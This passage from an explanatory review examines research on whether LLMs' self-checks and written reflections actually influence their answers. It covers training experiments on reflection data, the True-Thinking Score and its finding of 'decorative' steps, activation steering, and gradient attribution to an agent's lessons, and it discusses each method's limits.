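Kang and colleagues also tested whether self-checking makes good training material. They selected chains of thought in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the chains off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that wrote each chain finished it from the cut. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets cut later, which contained more reflections, covered fewer problems.

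They used these sets to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With chains written by Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Reflection added only 0.3, even though the models trained on six answers wrote about 5,600 more tokens of it per problem.

So the extra text helped mainly by changing the models' weights during training, which improved their first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the text showed the models more ways to solve each problem. If so, training on several independent solutions to each problem, with no self-checking, might work equally well.

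These chains mostly confirmed right answers, so they gave the models few corrections to learn from. To address this, Kang and colleagues ran a further experiment with two chains for each of about 6,000 problems. In one chain, Qwen3-8B turned a wrong answer into a right one, and in the other, every candidate answer was right. They varied how often they used the chain with the correction.

| Problems with a corrected error in the training chain | Llama: accuracy | Llama: chance of fixing a wrong answer | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: chance of fixing a wrong answer |
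|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Training on corrections made no consistent difference, and neither model became better at fixing its own wrong answers, even when every training chain included a correction. The corrections came from another model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model learns from corrections it writes itself. Any change from a wrong answer to a right one also counted as a correction, whether or not the chain explained the error.

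Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the benefit of reflection by 0.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Most of the improvement in *Reflect, Retry, Reward* also appeared on the first attempt.

### The True-Thinking Score

Counting changed answers can't show whether a model used a particular sentence in its chain of thought. Zhao, Sun and colleagues tried to measure this by giving each sentence a True-Thinking Score. They alter the sentence slightly and measure how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changes.

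The researchers alter a step by adding or subtracting up to 3 from each number in it, or delete the step if it has no numbers. They then stop the chain right after that step, add a cue for the final result, and measure the probability of the original answer. They do this both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too.

Let $s$ be the step and $C$ the earlier steps, with $s'$ and $C'$ as their altered versions. If $p(C, s)$ is the probability of the original answer after $C$ and $s$, the score is

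$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|p(C,s) - p(C,s')| + |p(C',s) - p(C',s')|\,\Big)$$

Suppose a model has worked out that three jars hold 80, 160 and 20 marbles, or 260 in total, and then writes a step that checks the sum. These invented probabilities are for the answer 260:

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

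The score is half of 0.52, or 0.26. With the earlier steps intact, the check seems to do almost nothing, because the model can get the answer from those steps. Altering them shows that the model can also get the answer from the check. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. The check would have counted as decorative if the two differences had been 0.001 and 0.002, which would have given a score of 0.0015.

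### How many steps have an effect

Most steps score close to zero. On AIME problems, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had an average score of about 0.03, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. On MATH, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of all steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were self-checks, including every step of the octagon check.

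Experiments that delete steps give the scores some support. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own chains with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its reasoning shrank from 732 tokens to 488. They call this a 66% reduction, but it is actually a reduction of one third. The model apparently didn't need to write the low-scoring steps to keep its accuracy.

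### What a low score can miss

A redundant step can score low even if the model used it. Suppose a model checks its answer in two ways and would have changed the answer if either check had failed. Altering one check may make little difference, because the other still supports the answer.

Altering the earlier steps is meant to deal with this, but it doesn't always remove the answer. In another example from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than a billionth of a percentage point, whether the earlier steps are intact or altered. But the alteration only affects numbers, so "cot *x*" remains in the earlier text. The model can still copy the answer from there, so the test can't show whether it would have used the check if the answer had been removed.

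The timing of the measurement is a bigger problem for error explanations. The score depends on the answer the model gives immediately after the step, and a remark such as "I left out the first jar" may not change that answer until the model has redone the sum. If the remark leads the model to redo the sum, it matters a great deal, but it could still score near zero while the new sum scores high.

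The formula also ignores whether the probability rises or falls, so a step that misleads the model can score as highly as one that corrects it.

Lee and colleagues used another measure of causal influence and found a related problem. The measured links between steps didn't match the links that the text expresses, such as one step checking or contradicting another. Readers may be wrong about which steps matter, or the measure may miss some real connections.

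### Steering a model towards its own checks

Zhao, Sun and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They took the average hidden state of steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps that scored zero. The result is a direction they could add to a step's hidden states to make the model use that step more, or subtract to make it use the step less.

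They tested this in two ways:

- In the engagement test, the model has ignored an altered step and answered correctly. Adding the direction should make it use the altered step and get the answer wrong.
- In the disengagement test, an altered step has misled the model. Subtracting the direction should restore the right answer.

The table shows how often the answer flipped on MATH at whichever layer worked best. The direction came from a different set of problems, and the baseline is a random change of the same size.

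| Model | Engagement: direction | Engagement: random | Disengagement: direction | Disengagement: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama, 8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron, 1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The engagement results are fairly convincing for Qwen and Nemotron, but much weaker for Llama. In the disengagement test, random changes did almost as well for Llama, perhaps because any disturbance to a misleading step makes the model rely on the rest of the text. The engagement test also counts any wrong answer as a success, even one that doesn't follow from the altered step.

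The most relevant result concerns cases in which the model ignored a correct self-check. The researchers altered the earlier steps and kept the cases in which the model wrote a wrong answer despite a correct check with very low scores. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in at most about 51% of these cases.

This intervention changes how the model uses a text without changing the words. It shows that a correct check can have no effect on a model's behaviour even when the model is capable of using it. So an explanation that doesn't change what a model does may still contain the right information. The researchers created the errors and selected cases in which the check had failed to help, so the 51% doesn't measure how often models fail to act on their own checks in normal use.

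### Measuring attribution to an agent's lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, whose agents often did equally well with meaningless text in place of lessons, used a different kind of internal measurement to find out which parts of an agent's prompt most affected its next output.

Their method builds on gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. It can be misleading when the model is already nearly certain, because small changes then make no difference. Integrated gradients, in its usual form, avoids this by starting from a blank input $x'$, moving gradually to the real input $x$, and adding up the gradients along the way:

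$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output and $x_i$ is one part of the input. Suppose increasing an input from 0 to 0.5 raises a probability from 0 to 1, and any further increase has no effect. At an input of 1, the plain gradient is zero, but the integrated gradient is 1, because the input accounts for the whole rise.

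Zhao, Wang and colleagues use this name for a different formula, which multiplies the model's attention weights (how much each token draws on earlier ones) by the size of the gradient instead of calculating such a sum. To save memory on long prompts, they replaced this product with the average size of the gradient for each token's numerical representation. So when the model is nearly certain, their scores can still miss an input that matters.

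They applied this to Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld's household tasks. The lessons scored low throughout the model's layers. Transcripts of earlier successful runs had moderate, stable scores, and the agent's record of its current run scored highest, especially in the later layers. Four smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. This pattern fits their finding that altering transcripts affected success more than altering lessons did.

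An attribution score estimates the effect of a tiny numerical change, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced a lesson, which changes many words at once. The scores are also hard to interpret because each is an average over tokens. When the researchers deleted the lessons but kept the heading, that part of the prompt scored higher in the early and middle layers. The few tokens of a heading can have a higher average than a long lesson without having more total influence.

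The researchers also measured attribution just before the agent's final action, so they could have missed an earlier influence. In the mug example, the explanation that the lamp was on desk 1 might have determined where the model went first. By the time it switched on the lamp, the model could see from the record of the current run that it was already at desk 1 with the mug, and could choose its last action from that record alone. The explanation would then score low even if it had determined the course of the whole run.

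### From a step in a chain to a later attempt

An explanation carried to a later attempt could have more influence than a self-check. The model usually writes it after learning that the attempt failed, so most explanations don't just confirm a right answer. If the new prompt leaves out the failed attempt, the explanation may also be the only record of what the model learned from that attempt. This removes much of the redundancy that lowers self-checks' scores within a chain of thought.

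The low scores for self-checks therefore don't show that Reflexion's explanations have no effect. Researchers could test those explanations the same way, by changing one detail at a time, such as the location or the advice about the order in the mug example, and measuring how the probability of the model's next action changes. Probabilities can reveal smaller effects than success rates can, so this would need fewer tasks than most of the retry experiments. It would show only whether the explanation influences the next action, and researchers would have to let the model finish the task to find out whether the explanation helped.
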